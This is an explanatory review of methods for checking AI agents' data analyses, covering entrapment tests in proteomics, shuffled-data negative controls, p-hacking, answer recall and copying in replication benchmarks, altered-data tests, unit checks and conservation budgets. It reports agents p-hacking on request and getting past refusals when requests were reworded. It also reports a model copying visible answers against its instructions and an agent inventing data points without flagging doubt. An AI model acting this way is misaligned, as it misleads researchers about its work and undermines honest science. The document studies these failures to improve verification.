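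To estimate how many matches are wrong, researchers add decoys to the database, which are reversed or shuffled versions of the real peptides (the targets). The method assumes that a wrong match is as likely to land on a decoy as on a target. If 1,000 targets and 10 decoys score above a cut-off, about 10 of those targets are probably wrong. The estimated false discovery rate, the share of reported discoveries expected to be false, is 10 / 1,000, or 1%. The program then removes the decoys and reports the targets.

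*Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly stricter rule. If T targets and D decoys pass the cut-off, (D + 1) / T must not exceed the chosen rate. For 1,000 targets and a 1% limit, this allows 9 decoys, not 10. Mathematicians have proved that the rule controls the average false discovery rate if wrong matches are at least as likely to be decoys as targets.

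Modern programs can break this condition. Many train a classifier to rank the matches, using decoys as examples of wrong ones. If the classifier learns to recognize the decoys themselves, it can push them below the cut-off while leaving wrong targets above it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reported targets are wrong but only 2 decoys remain. The program will report a false discovery rate of 0.2% when the true share is 1%.

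### Testing the estimate with entrapment

Entrapment tests the program's estimate of its false discovery rate. Researchers add false peptides to the database, either taken from a species that isn't in the sample or made by shuffling real sequences. The program can't distinguish these from ordinary targets, and every one it reports is a known mistake.

If the program reports N_T original targets and N_E entrapment peptides, and r is the size of the entrapment set divided by the size of the original set, then:

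- lower bound on the false share = N_E / (N_T + N_E)
- estimated upper bound = N_E × (1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E)

The upper bound is higher because some original targets are also wrong matches, which can't be told apart from the correct ones. Suppose the two sets are the same size and a program reports 1,000 peptides at a claimed rate of 1%. If 8 are entrapment peptides, at least 0.8% of the list is false. About 8 of the original targets are probably false too, which gives 1.6%. The claimed rate lies between these bounds, so the test is inconclusive. With 4 entrapment peptides, the upper bound would be 0.8%, which supports the claim, and with 20, the lower bound would be 2%, which contradicts it.

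Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published entrapment studies and judged that only three had used a valid method for showing that a program controls its errors. Several had used a lower bound on the error rate, which can reveal a failure but can't show that the rate is low enough.

They also tested the entrapment estimates against a known answer. They searched data from a mixture of 18 known proteins against a database in which castor-bean peptides outnumbered the mixture's peptides 636 to 1. Nearly all wrong matches would land on castor-bean or entrapment peptides, so they could count them directly. Their upper estimates closely matched this count.

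They then tested current software. Established programs for one kind of data, in which the machine tries to break up one peptide at a time, generally seemed to control their errors. The results were worse for data-independent acquisition, in which the machine breaks up many peptides together and their spectra overlap. With each program set to a false discovery rate of 1%, Wen and colleagues found these error rates for lists of proteins:

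| Program | Datasets on which it failed | Estimated share of false proteins, from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 7 of 10 | 0.8% to 3.5% |
| Spectronaut | 10 of 10 | 1.1% to 5.6% |
| EncyclopeDIA | 4 of 4 | 3.2% to 9.1% |

Most peptide-level results were inconclusive. The clearest failures came from single-cell data, where at least 2.3% of DIA-NN's discoveries and 3.8% of Spectronaut's were false. There, DIA-NN reported about 48% more peptides than it would have with a cut-off that kept the estimated error rate at 1%.

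A program that underestimates its errors reports more proteins, so it can look better than one that estimates them accurately. An agent that tries several programs and keeps the one that reports the most proteins will tend to choose a program with this fault.

Critics have argued that it is circular to use shuffled entrapment peptides to test a method that relies on shuffled decoys. Wen and colleagues agree that this can be a problem, but not for the lower bound, which only requires that the entrapment peptides are absent from the sample. Their evidence that a program fails is therefore stronger than any evidence that one works. The evaluation of *ProjDIA*, a newer search program, reports the observed share of entrapment peptides separately from the corrected estimate.

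### Giving an agent shuffled data

An agent that interprets its own results can also find effects in noise by misjudging the evidence. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark of published research questions. One question was whether schools with fewer students per teacher have better academic results. The agent wrote and ran its own analysis, then scored its answer from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes").

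To create the negative control, the researchers shuffled each column independently. They also made five changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with generic ones
- shuffling the column names
- stating a strong belief that the answer is yes
- stating a strong belief that the answer is no

They ran the agent 20 times with each change on both the real and the shuffled data, for 200 runs per dataset. They then applied two checks. The Yes check requires the average score on the real data to be significantly above 50. The Overlap check measures how much the spreads of scores on real and shuffled data overlap, from 0 when they are completely separate to 1 when they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

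Rewolinski and colleagues first tried the checks on simulated signals of known strength. They replaced each outcome with a prediction from the other columns plus random noise, so that the columns explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. The agent's scores generally rose as the signal got stronger, but they fell in two datasets because the signal ran in the opposite direction to the effect in the question.

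On the original data, five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and the school dataset passed only the Yes check. Four of the results show the range:

| Question | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
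| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |

The paper's summary correctly states that a "yes" is poorly supported in 6 of the 11 datasets, but the agent's average answer was "no" in five of those six. The school dataset was the only one where it leaned towards "yes" without passing the Overlap check. Even there, it usually gave the shuffled data low scores, and much of the overlap arose because its answers on the real data varied widely. The result is better evidence that the agent was inconsistent than that it mistook noise for an effect.

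A single run of the agent could still be misleading, because every dataset had at least one run that ended in "yes". Most classifications settled within five runs, but the mortgage result needed about 100.

The agent sometimes found effects in the shuffled data. In one run, 25.7% of people without children had had an affair, compared with 24.7% of those with children. The agent's tests gave no evidence of a difference (p-values of 0.78 and 0.87), but it scored the claim that children reduce affairs at 80. In another run, on how quickly chimpanzees crack nuts, one model gave a p-value of 0.012 for sex. Age and help from other chimpanzees had no significant effect, and a second model found no significant effects. The agent chose the one significant result and answered with a weak "yes".

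Shuffling every column separately also makes this test too easy in one respect. Suppose richer districts have smaller classes and better exam results, but class size makes no difference to results. An analysis that ignores income will wrongly attribute the better results to smaller classes. In the shuffled data, income is no longer related to class size or results, so the same analysis will find nothing and pass. A harder negative control would keep the real incomes and class sizes and simulate exam results that depend only on income. Rewolinski and colleagues leave controls that preserve such relationships to future work. They also tested only one main agent, which newer models have since replaced.

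### Searching until something is significant

A negative control can also miss false positives that arise when an agent searches through many analyses before the control is run. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of pure noise and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But if a researcher then freezes the winning script and runs it on permuted data, it will produce false positives only about 5% of the time and pass. As with signals planted too late in a pipeline, the test has to start before the step that causes the error. The researcher needs to give the agent permuted data with the original instructions and let it repeat the whole search.

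Agents make it easy to p-hack, which means searching for an analysis that gives the desired result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes users who asked an agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether it could find a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date, and says such requests sometimes worked. The paper also cites an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which rewording a request got past coding agents' refusals to p-hack.

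Agents given the same instruction may search for a favourable result in different ways. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. Two agents changed different modelling decisions, and their changes were almost uncorrelated. In 5 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 under the ordinary instructions, one agent counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates was significant. If the estimates are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, this rule raises the chance to nearly 10%. A check designed to catch one agent's changes could therefore miss another's.

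An agent can also reach a false positive without searching. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis tests on real data, describes a case where GPT-5.4 detected a few extreme values but still used linear regression. Those values produced a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which extreme values affect much less, found no significant relationship.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), however, researchers read the code and raw model outputs behind two papers written by agents. Of 11 people asked, 7 had expected the agent to p-hack or select favourable results, but the agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on those results too early, which would be a different error. Two papers are too few to show how agents usually behave.

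Researchers can also search for a significant result by varying their prompts. Many now use language models to label or generate data, then test the output for an effect. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how someone can reword the instructions or change the temperature until the result is significant, leaving no sign of the failed attempts in the final paper. The paper proposes committing to the analysis in advance and running it on the next model to be released, since nobody can tune a prompt on a model that isn't available yet. But if the effect then disappears, the cause could be either the earlier tuning or a real difference between the models.

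## Does reproducing a published result show that the AI did the analysis?

A researcher can use a published paper as a known-answer check by giving an agent the paper's data and question, letting it write and run its own analysis, and comparing its number with the published one. This check is convenient but weaker than a blind test with a planted signal, because the published answer is public and the agent can match it without a sound analysis.

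Suppose a published trial found that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg. An agent that reports 5 may have analysed the data properly, or it may have done one of these things instead:

- recalled the number, because its training data included the paper
- copied the number from text supplied with the data, such as the abstract
- steered its choices towards the number, for example by dropping patients until the result came close to 5
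- guessed 5, because similar drugs usually have about that effect

Steering is especially hard to spot because the final script really does calculate 5 from the data.

Matching a published result is stronger evidence that an analysis is sound when unsound analyses rarely match. If a sound analysis matches 90% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time, a match multiplies the odds that the analysis is sound by 90/5, or 18. If the agent can see the answer and unsound analyses match 45% of the time, the multiplier falls to 2. Starting from even odds, a match would make the analysis 95% likely to be sound in the first case and 67% in the second.

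### Astrophysics papers with the answers hidden and visible

In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how much recall, guessing and copying can raise an agent's score. They chose 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers and worked with their authors to define 111 tasks with numerical answers and tolerances. One easy task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). One of the hardest is to write a program that calculates the gravitational forces among many particles, then measure the program's typical error. Agents received the data and the paper, with the answers masked and the figures removed.

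The researchers estimated recall and guessing by taking away the models' tools for running code and requiring them to answer every task. They measured copying by leaving the answers in the papers and repeating the ordinary test once per model. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model got right, averaged over the papers.

| Model | Answers masked | No computation | Answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
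| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 | 8 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| o3 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 8 | 23 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score more than doubled when it could see the answers, although its instructions told it to calculate every result itself. The paper describes gains of 15 to 20 points or more for certain agents, but its table shows a gain that large only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three others gained 7 to 9 points, and the remaining three scored slightly lower, possibly by chance. Copying often followed several failed attempts at a task, so a match is least trustworthy on the problems an agent finds hardest.

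Without computation, no model got more than about 8% right. In the ordinary test, o3 got 16% right and o4-mini got 14%, so recall and guessing could account for about half of their correct answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they could account for less than a quarter. Ye and colleagues caution that the no-computation rates aren't a strict upper limit on recall. After masking the answers and improving the instructions, they saw no evidence of guessing or copying in their final runs.

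Newer models have since replaced all seven. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that an older model's score is a poor guide to a newer one's. For example, the top result on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% by February 2026. But reproducing whole papers is still difficult for recent models. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several disciplines, GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit but passed 90% on only 13 of 93 tasks. It scored 73% for modelling and 53% for validation.

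### Effect sizes in social science

Social scientists measure outcomes on different scales, so they often convert their results to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the text, data and main claim of 180 published studies. They ran it five times on each study and averaged the results. Of the 169 studies with a usable estimate, 24% had an average within 0.05 of the published d, and 50% were within 0.20. Claude reached the published conclusion in 80%.

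That last figure is the weakest evidence. Every claim stated the direction of an effect, and the answer form offered "same conclusion as original study" as an option, so an agent that always chose it would have scored 100%. Guessing could also succeed under the wider tolerance, because an agent that answered 0.3 every time would come within 0.20 of every published effect from 0.1 to 0.5.

To test for recall, the researchers gave the model each study's reference and claim without the data and asked what it knew about the result. They would flag any answer within 0.05 of the published d. The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published value. But the prompt told it not to guess and allowed it to answer "unknown", whereas Ye and colleagues forced their models to answer. The test is good evidence against exact recall, but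 it can't show how often a guess would match. Holtdirk and colleagues add that a model that has seen a paper may write a more suitable analysis even if it can't remember the result.

The paper's comparison of different instructions gives some evidence against copying. When the agent could read only the abstract, it came within 0.05 of the published effect in 22% of studies. If it had often copied numbers from the results section, removing that section should have made a bigger difference. The rate also changed little when the agent was told to expect the claim to hold (24%) or to doubt it (28%).

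There is some evidence that the agent stayed close to the published analysis. Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of the studies. The agent's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only at 0.11 with the human analysts' estimates. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent's approach was narrower and closer to the paper's, while the human analysts were free to choose their own methods. Following the published method is legitimate, but it makes the agent's result a less independent check on the paper.

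Looser criteria produce higher scores. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested AI agents on 48 social-science papers that people had already reproduced. The three best agents' coefficients had the same sign as the original over 85% of the time and fell inside its 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. Random guessing would get the sign right half the time, and if the original estimate was imprecise, many wrong answers would fall inside its interval.

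### Rediscovering a finding

A harder test withholds the method as well as the result. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from 30 machine-learning papers and asked them to design and run their own experiments. One question was how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. In the published result, accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

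The researchers used a language model to split each agent's conclusion into separate claims and compare them with the paper's. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 score of 46.7%. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so newer agents may do better.

Withholding the method exposes weak experimental design. In a study of racial bias in medical predictions, the original researchers removed every sign of race from patients' notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. All the agents added labels without first removing the other clues about race, and two scored zero.

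The model could still have recalled the published result, because the score depends only on the written conclusions. Wang and colleagues tested for recall by comparing each model's scores on papers published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. They found no consistent advantage for older papers. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 scored 44.5% on older papers and 23.1% on newer ones, but on hard tasks it scored 22.6% on older papers and 31.0% on newer ones. Each group contained only one to eight papers, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

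### When the data cannot supply the answer

On some problems, an agent can match the literature even though its data contain no information about the answer. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, a system of cooperating agents for cosmology, on 14 calculations with reference solutions and four research problems with published answers. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One research problem was to fit measurements of Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all reach nearly the same brightness, so fainter ones are farther away. A supernova's redshift, the stretching of its light, shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion.

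The fit had two unknowns. The Hubble constant, H₀, is the rate at which the universe expands today, and Ω_Λ is the share of the universe's energy that is dark energy. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, m, where a larger number means a fainter object. For a supernova at redshift z:

m = M − 5 log₁₀ H₀ + 5 log₁₀ D(z, Ω_Λ) + constant

M is the supernovae's true brightness, expressed as a magnitude, and D describes how distance grows with redshift. Raising H₀ by 10% lowers every observed magnitude by 0.21, and raising M by the same amount cancels the change exactly. Supernova data can be used to estimate Ω_Λ, which changes the shape of the curve, but not H₀ unless M is measured separately.

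Four of the five runs finished, and all four gave a value of Ω_Λ very close to the published 0.72. In each of them, the agent also reported H₀ as a measurement without a warning. According to Rawat and Flek, the posterior for H₀ only reflected the prior, which treated every value from 50 to 90 km/s/Mpc as equally likely. The prior's mean is 70, and most published measurements lie between about 67 and 74. An agent that learned nothing about H₀ from the data would therefore report about 70 ± 12 and agree with the literature.

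Rawat and Flek criticize the system for adding H₀ against its instructions, but the prompt they print asks for both unknowns. It would be fairer to criticize the system for giving no warning. They also don't report the H₀ values, so readers can't compare them with the prior. In addition, the data file lists distance moduli, m − M, so someone had already assumed a value for M. A fit that uses these numbers as given will return the H₀ implied by that assumption, possibly with a small error bar.

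Changing the prior is a simple way to check whether it determines the answer. If the allowed range becomes 60 to 100 and the estimate moves from 70 to 80, the estimate came from the prior. On another research problem, CMBAgent's estimates of a galaxy's mass varied almost 800-fold between runs, so comparing them with the published value did expose the failure.

### When the agent supplies the reference data

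A comparison with published data is also worthless if the agent made up the data. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used agents to extend the tests of TMAP8. This program simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion reactors. One new test compared the simulation with an experiment on how another form of hydrogen escapes from heated tungsten.

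The researchers wanted to test a simulation against measurements in a published figure, so they asked an agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, to read the values off the curves. It captured some complex trends but omitted some points and invented others, without flagging any doubt about its accuracy. The researchers then extracted the values by hand. If they had trusted the agent's output, they would have tested the simulation against partly invented data, and any later tuning would have fitted the simulation to that data. Drawing the extracted points over the original figure is a quick way to catch such errors.

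In another test, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had to implement a published model of tritium release. The paper was ambiguous about a term for the tritium that escapes as heat repairs defects in the material, and the agent left the term out. The simulation then overestimated the trapped tritium, and human review and testing revealed the omission. The researchers later tuned the model to the experimental curve, which reduced the typical error from 23.1% to 9.2%. As with spike-ins that an analyst has used for correction, the closer fit isn't independent evidence, because the model was tuned to match that curve.

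### Making a match more informative

Masking the answers in a paper prevents an agent from copying them. Ye and colleagues had a language model replace the answers in each paper, then had a model search the masked text for any that had been missed, at a cost of less than $5 per paper. An agent can still recall what it learned in training, and the variable names may be enough to prompt this. Rewolinski and colleagues used generic column names partly to test for such recall.

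A model can't recall a result published after its training data end. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), every agent scored lower on more recent papers. Recall of older results could explain this, but recent papers may also be harder to reproduce. Researchers who test only on papers published after the training data end have to find newer ones for each new model.

Unpublished problems stay useful as tests for longer. *GeneBench Pro*, a successor to Li and Ho's genetics benchmark, has 129 problems. Its makers published only ten, gave 50 to an independent testing company, and kept the rest private. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the full set. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems, and the makers redesigned those where the data did not determine the answer clearly enough. This precaution would also have helped with the supernova problem. A laboratory can build a similar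 test from its own unpublished results.

Altering the data can expose recall, copying, steering and guessing in one test. In the blood-pressure trial, a researcher could subtract another 3 mmHg from every final reading in the drug group. If the analysis compares the two groups' average changes, the correct answer becomes exactly 8 mmHg. The agent analyses the original and altered data in separate sessions, with the same instructions and text.

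| Original data | Altered data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | The agent calculated the answer from the data |
| 5 | 5 | The answer came from memory, the text or a guess, or the agent steered towards it |
| 4 | 7 | The agent used the data, but made an error or a different choice in the analysis |

If the alteration contradicts well-known science, a careful agent may report that the data look wrong. The scoring should count this as a sound response.

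*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes this kind of test for data on gene activity in individual cells. It uses three kinds of altered data:

- Null versions shuffle the cells and genes to remove the effect.
- Withdrawal versions remove something the question depends on, such as the gene it asks about, so the agent should say that it can't answer.
- Flip versions change the answer, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell.

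The researchers recalculate the relevant statistic on every altered file to confirm that it changed as intended. During development, one agent discovered that a file had been swapped from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. Summaries stored with the data would also have shown the original results. The researchers now pass every file, including the unaltered ones, through the same program, so that the versions differ only in the evidence they contain.

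*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) reversed five well-known ecological relationships in a table of observations. The AI system proposed many hypotheses without examining the data, then tested them on observations it had set aside. Most of the hypotheses failed, and those that survived matched the reversed relationships. Anyone judging the system by its first proposals would have greatly overestimated how much its final results relied on prior knowledge.

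### When the published result is wrong

If a published result is wrong, an agent that copies the paper's mistake will pass a test that a sound analysis will fail. Sound work can also fail when the paper is right, because researchers can make different defensible choices. The human reanalyses that Holtdirk and colleagues used for comparison came within 0.05 of the published effect in only 28% of studies, compared with 40% for the agent. If all those human analyses were sound, a test with that tolerance would wrongly fail 72% of them.

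Wang and colleagues checked whether their scoring penalized reasonable alternatives. Only 5% to 11% of the claims marked wrong were plausible alternatives to the published findings. Most of the others either did not address the question or contradicted the paper, though a claim that contradicts the paper is an error only if the paper is right.

One solution is to include published claims that are known to have failed. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) used 39 claims that human teams had retested on new data. Twenty held up and 19 did not, so an agent that always predicted that the claim would hold up would be right 51% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 30 of the 39 claims, or 77%. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 62% to 87%. GPT-5-mini agreed on 19, no better than chance.

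The scoring program can be wrong too. In Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, agents try to reproduce published results using the original code. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with Claude Code than with the benchmark's own agent software, especially after someone corrected a few grading errors by hand. The maintainers then declared the benchmark solved.

When an agent's number differs from the published one, a researcher can run the original code, if it is available, on the same data. If the code returns the published number, comparing the two analyses step by step will show where they diverge. If it doesn't, the published number may be wrong, or it may come from a different version of the data or software.

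## What can units, conservation laws and rough estimates catch?

Even when there is no published number to compare with, a correct result has to be consistent with certain facts. A length can't come out in seconds, water that flows into a lake must either stay there or leave, and an adult doesn't weigh 6 kg. Checks based on such facts take little effort, and an agent can run them on almost any analysis, but many wrong results pass them.

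### Dimensional analysis

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, mass or time. A unit is an agreed amount of a dimension, such as a metre or a foot for length. Dimensional analysis tracks the dimensions through a calculation to check whether the result has the right one. Quantities can only be added or compared if they have the same dimension, but multiplying or dividing them can give a new one. For example, a speed in metres per second times a time in seconds gives a length in metres.

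Suppose an agent needs the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth. It depends on the pendulum's length, L, in metres, and on the acceleration due to gravity, g, in metres per second squared. The units show how the two must combine:

√(L/g) has the unit √(m ÷ m/s²) = √(s²) = s

The period of a pendulum is 2π√(L/g), which gives 2.0 seconds for a pendulum 1 metre long. If the agent writes √(g/L) by mistake, the result is in "per second" instead of seconds and fails the unit check. If the agent leaves out 2π, it gets 0.32 seconds, which is wrong but passes because 2π has no unit.

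### Libraries and checkers

The Python libraries Pint and astropy.units store each number together with its unit. If a script adds 3 metres to 2 feet, the library converts the feet and returns 3.61 metres. If the script adds 3 metres to 2 seconds, the library raises an error, so the mistake doesn't go unnoticed. This protection ends when a script removes the units, for example to pass the numbers to a program that doesn't accept them or to save them in a plain table.

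Other tools check the code before it runs. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) describes a compiler that checks dimensions as it translates code into a form the computer can run. In one example, the compiler accepts F − ma, a force minus a mass times an acceleration, because both terms are in newtons. If a programmer puts a velocity where the acceleration should be, the compiler rejects the code. It can't detect wrong input values or measure the numerical error.

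Labelling every variable takes a lot of work, which may be why few scientists use such tools. Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, extended CamFort, a checker for the language Fortran, so that it can work out most of the labels itself. Their example is the position of a moving object:

x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀

The terms on the right must all have the same unit as x. Once someone labels the units of x, the acceleration a and the starting speed v₀, CamFort infers that t is in seconds and x₀ in metres. Even without labels, it can find suspicious code. If a program adds x to its own square root, CamFort infers that x has no unit, which is a warning sign if x should be a length.

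Danish and colleagues tried the checker on three small parts of WRF, a weather model with over half a million lines of code. While labelling the first part, they found a line that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which made the result a trillion times too small. In the second, some intermediate results for wind speed had contradictory units. The third produced a false alarm because one term used a temperature change in kelvins and another used a change in degrees Celsius. A change of 5 kelvins equals a change of 5 degrees Celsius, even though the two scales have different zero points.

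The gram error also shows why conversions need special care. A checker can confirm that a constant is in micrograms per gram but may accept any value for it. Pint and astropy.units reduce this risk by using built-in conversion factors.

CamFort took 41 seconds to analyse a tsunami model of 2,706 lines, so running a similar check after each of an agent's edits would often be practical. Someone still has to supply the first unit labels. If an agent wrongly assumes that a column is in metres and labels it that way, the label and the code will agree, and the check will miss the error.

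### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The best-known unit error destroyed a spacecraft that cost $327 million, according to Danish and colleagues. NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather. The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed and occasionally fired small thrusters to keep the wheels from spinning too fast. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so the navigators had to account for this.

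NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the failure to a program on the ground that calculated the impulse of each thruster firing (force multiplied by duration). The program wrote its results to a file in pound-force seconds, but the file's specification called for newton seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which read the values as newton seconds, underestimated every impulse by a factor of 4.45.

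The navigators aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars on its first approach. On 23 September 1999 it passed behind the planet and never made contact again. Later calculations with the right units put its closest approach at about 57 km, below the 80 km that engineers considered the lowest survivable altitude.

Dimensional analysis alone would have missed this error, because both units are a force multiplied by a time. A library such as Pint would have converted the values if the first program had labelled them as pound-force seconds and the file had kept the label. But if a programmer had mislabelled the thruster data as newton seconds, the library would have passed on the wrong values without raising an error.

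The navigators had other chances to find the mistake. Problems with the file's format kept them from using it until April 1999, but within a week they saw signs that it understated the pushes. They could directly measure only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line, so the error was hard to pin down. Software on the spacecraft also calculated the effect of each firing in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know about these data until long after launch. NASA's investigators concluded that an early comparison of the spacecraft's figures with the tracking data might have revealed the problem. They also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. A known-answer check on one simulated firing, with the result read by the navigation software, could have exposed the factor of 4.45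 before launch.

### Wrong results in the right unit

Many errors leave the unit unchanged.

| Error | Example | Why a unit check accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pure number | Writing kinetic energy as mv² instead of ½mv² | The ½ has no unit |
| Degrees instead of radians | Asking for the sine of 30 degrees and getting −0.99 instead of 0.5 | Many tools treat angles as plain numbers, and sine functions usually expect radians |
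| Wrong quantity | Using a pipe's diameter as its radius, which makes its area four times too large | Both are lengths |
| Wrong label at the source | Reading a column of feet that someone labelled as metres | The tool relies on the label |

Different quantities can have the same dimensions. Energy and torque (the twisting effect of a force) are both a force multiplied by a length, so a basic unit checker wouldn't flag a script that adds them.

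Errors of the first kind can be very large. In Rawat and Flek's tests of the cosmology system CMBAgent, one task required CAMB, which predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. CAMB normally multiplies each value by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ is a number that increases as the patterns get finer. The task needed the values without this factor, but in most runs the agent omitted the setting that turns it off. Rawat and Flek report that the results were wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The extra factor has no unit, so a unit check would not have detected the error. These runs also used GPT-4o-mini, and the documentation the agent received didn't explain the convention.

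Some evidence suggests that unit errors are a small part of the problem. *CMPhysBench* (2025) sorted the mistakes that language models made on problems in condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. Fewer than 2% were unit errors. Mathematical and logical errors typically made up 20% to 30%, and many others came from applying the wrong concept or physical model. Those models are now old, and they were answering set problems. An agent that combines data files from several laboratories has more chances to confuse units.

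*LQCDMaster* (2026) gives a more recent example of errors that units can't reveal. Its agent writes programs for lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates how quarks behave on a grid of points in space and time. Automated checks found mistakes such as mismatched array indices, and the agent corrected them. Several programs for baryons, the family of particles that includes protons, then ran normally but gave the wrong numbers. Comparing their output with that of expert-written programs exposed the errors. Two involved the wrong convention for a sign or a phase, neither of which has a unit.

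### Balancing a lake's budget

Conservation laws can catch some errors that unit checks miss. Under these laws, certain quantities, such as mass and energy, can move or change form but can't appear or disappear. To apply one, an analyst draws up a budget of how much of the quantity enters, leaves and accumulates. The residual is the amount left unexplained.

For a lake that loses no water to the ground:

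residual = inflow − outflow − evaporation − gain in storage

Suppose rivers and rain bring 100 million cubic metres of water into a lake each year, a river carries away 60 million, 25 million evaporate, and the lake's volume grows by 15 million. In millions, the residual is 100 − 60 − 25 − 15 = 0, so the budget closes.

If an agent makes a conversion error and reports evaporation as 2.5 million cubic metres per year, the residual becomes 22.5 million. The units are still correct, but nearly a quarter of the inflow is unaccounted for.

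Real measurements are uncertain, so the residual is rarely exactly zero. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 million for inflow, 3 million for outflow, 5 million for evaporation and 1 million for storage. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the residual is √(5² + 3² + 5² + 1²), or about 7.7 million. A tolerance of two standard deviations would allow a residual of up to 15.5 million, which is tight enough to catch the faulty evaporation figure. But if the agent leaves out storage, the residual is 15 million and the budget still passes.

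Errors can also cancel. If both river gauges read 10 million too high, the budget becomes 110 − 70 − 25 − 15, and the residual is still zero.

A budget always closes if one term is calculated from the others, even when the data are wrong. Evaporation is hard to measure, so an agent might calculate it as inflow minus outflow minus the gain in storage. If the agent misreads the inflow as 110 million, it gets an evaporation of 35 million and still gets a residual of exactly zero. A closed budget is evidence only if each term was measured or calculated independently. An agent therefore needs to report where each term came from, and a residual of exactly zero from noisy data is suspicious.

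### Closing the sea-level budget

Scientists use the same method on the oceans. Seas rise because water expands as it warms and because ice and water flow in from the land. A group organized by the World Climate Research Programme added up these contributions from 1993 onwards and compared the total with satellite measurements, which showed the sea rising by an average of about 3.1 mm a year. In the group's 2018 results, warming water accounted for 42% of the rise, glaciers for 21%, the Greenland ice sheet for 15% and the Antarctic ice sheet for 8%.

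That left 14%, or about 0.4 mm a year, unexplained. Some of it could be measurement error, and some could come from changes in the water stored on land, for example when people pump groundwater or fill reservoirs. If the scientists had called the missing 14% "land water", the budget would have closed perfectly without testing anything. From 2005 on, they could instead use satellites that measure changes in gravity, which show how much water the oceans have gained. With these data, the budget closed to within 0.3 mm a year.

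The result is good evidence that no large contribution is missing, but it doesn't show that each contribution is right. An overestimate for glaciers could offset an underestimate for Greenland.

### Conservation in simulations

A budget test can be much stricter for a computer simulation than for a real lake, because the program calculates every flow. If both the equations and the numerical method used to solve them conserve water, the total should stay constant except for tiny rounding errors.

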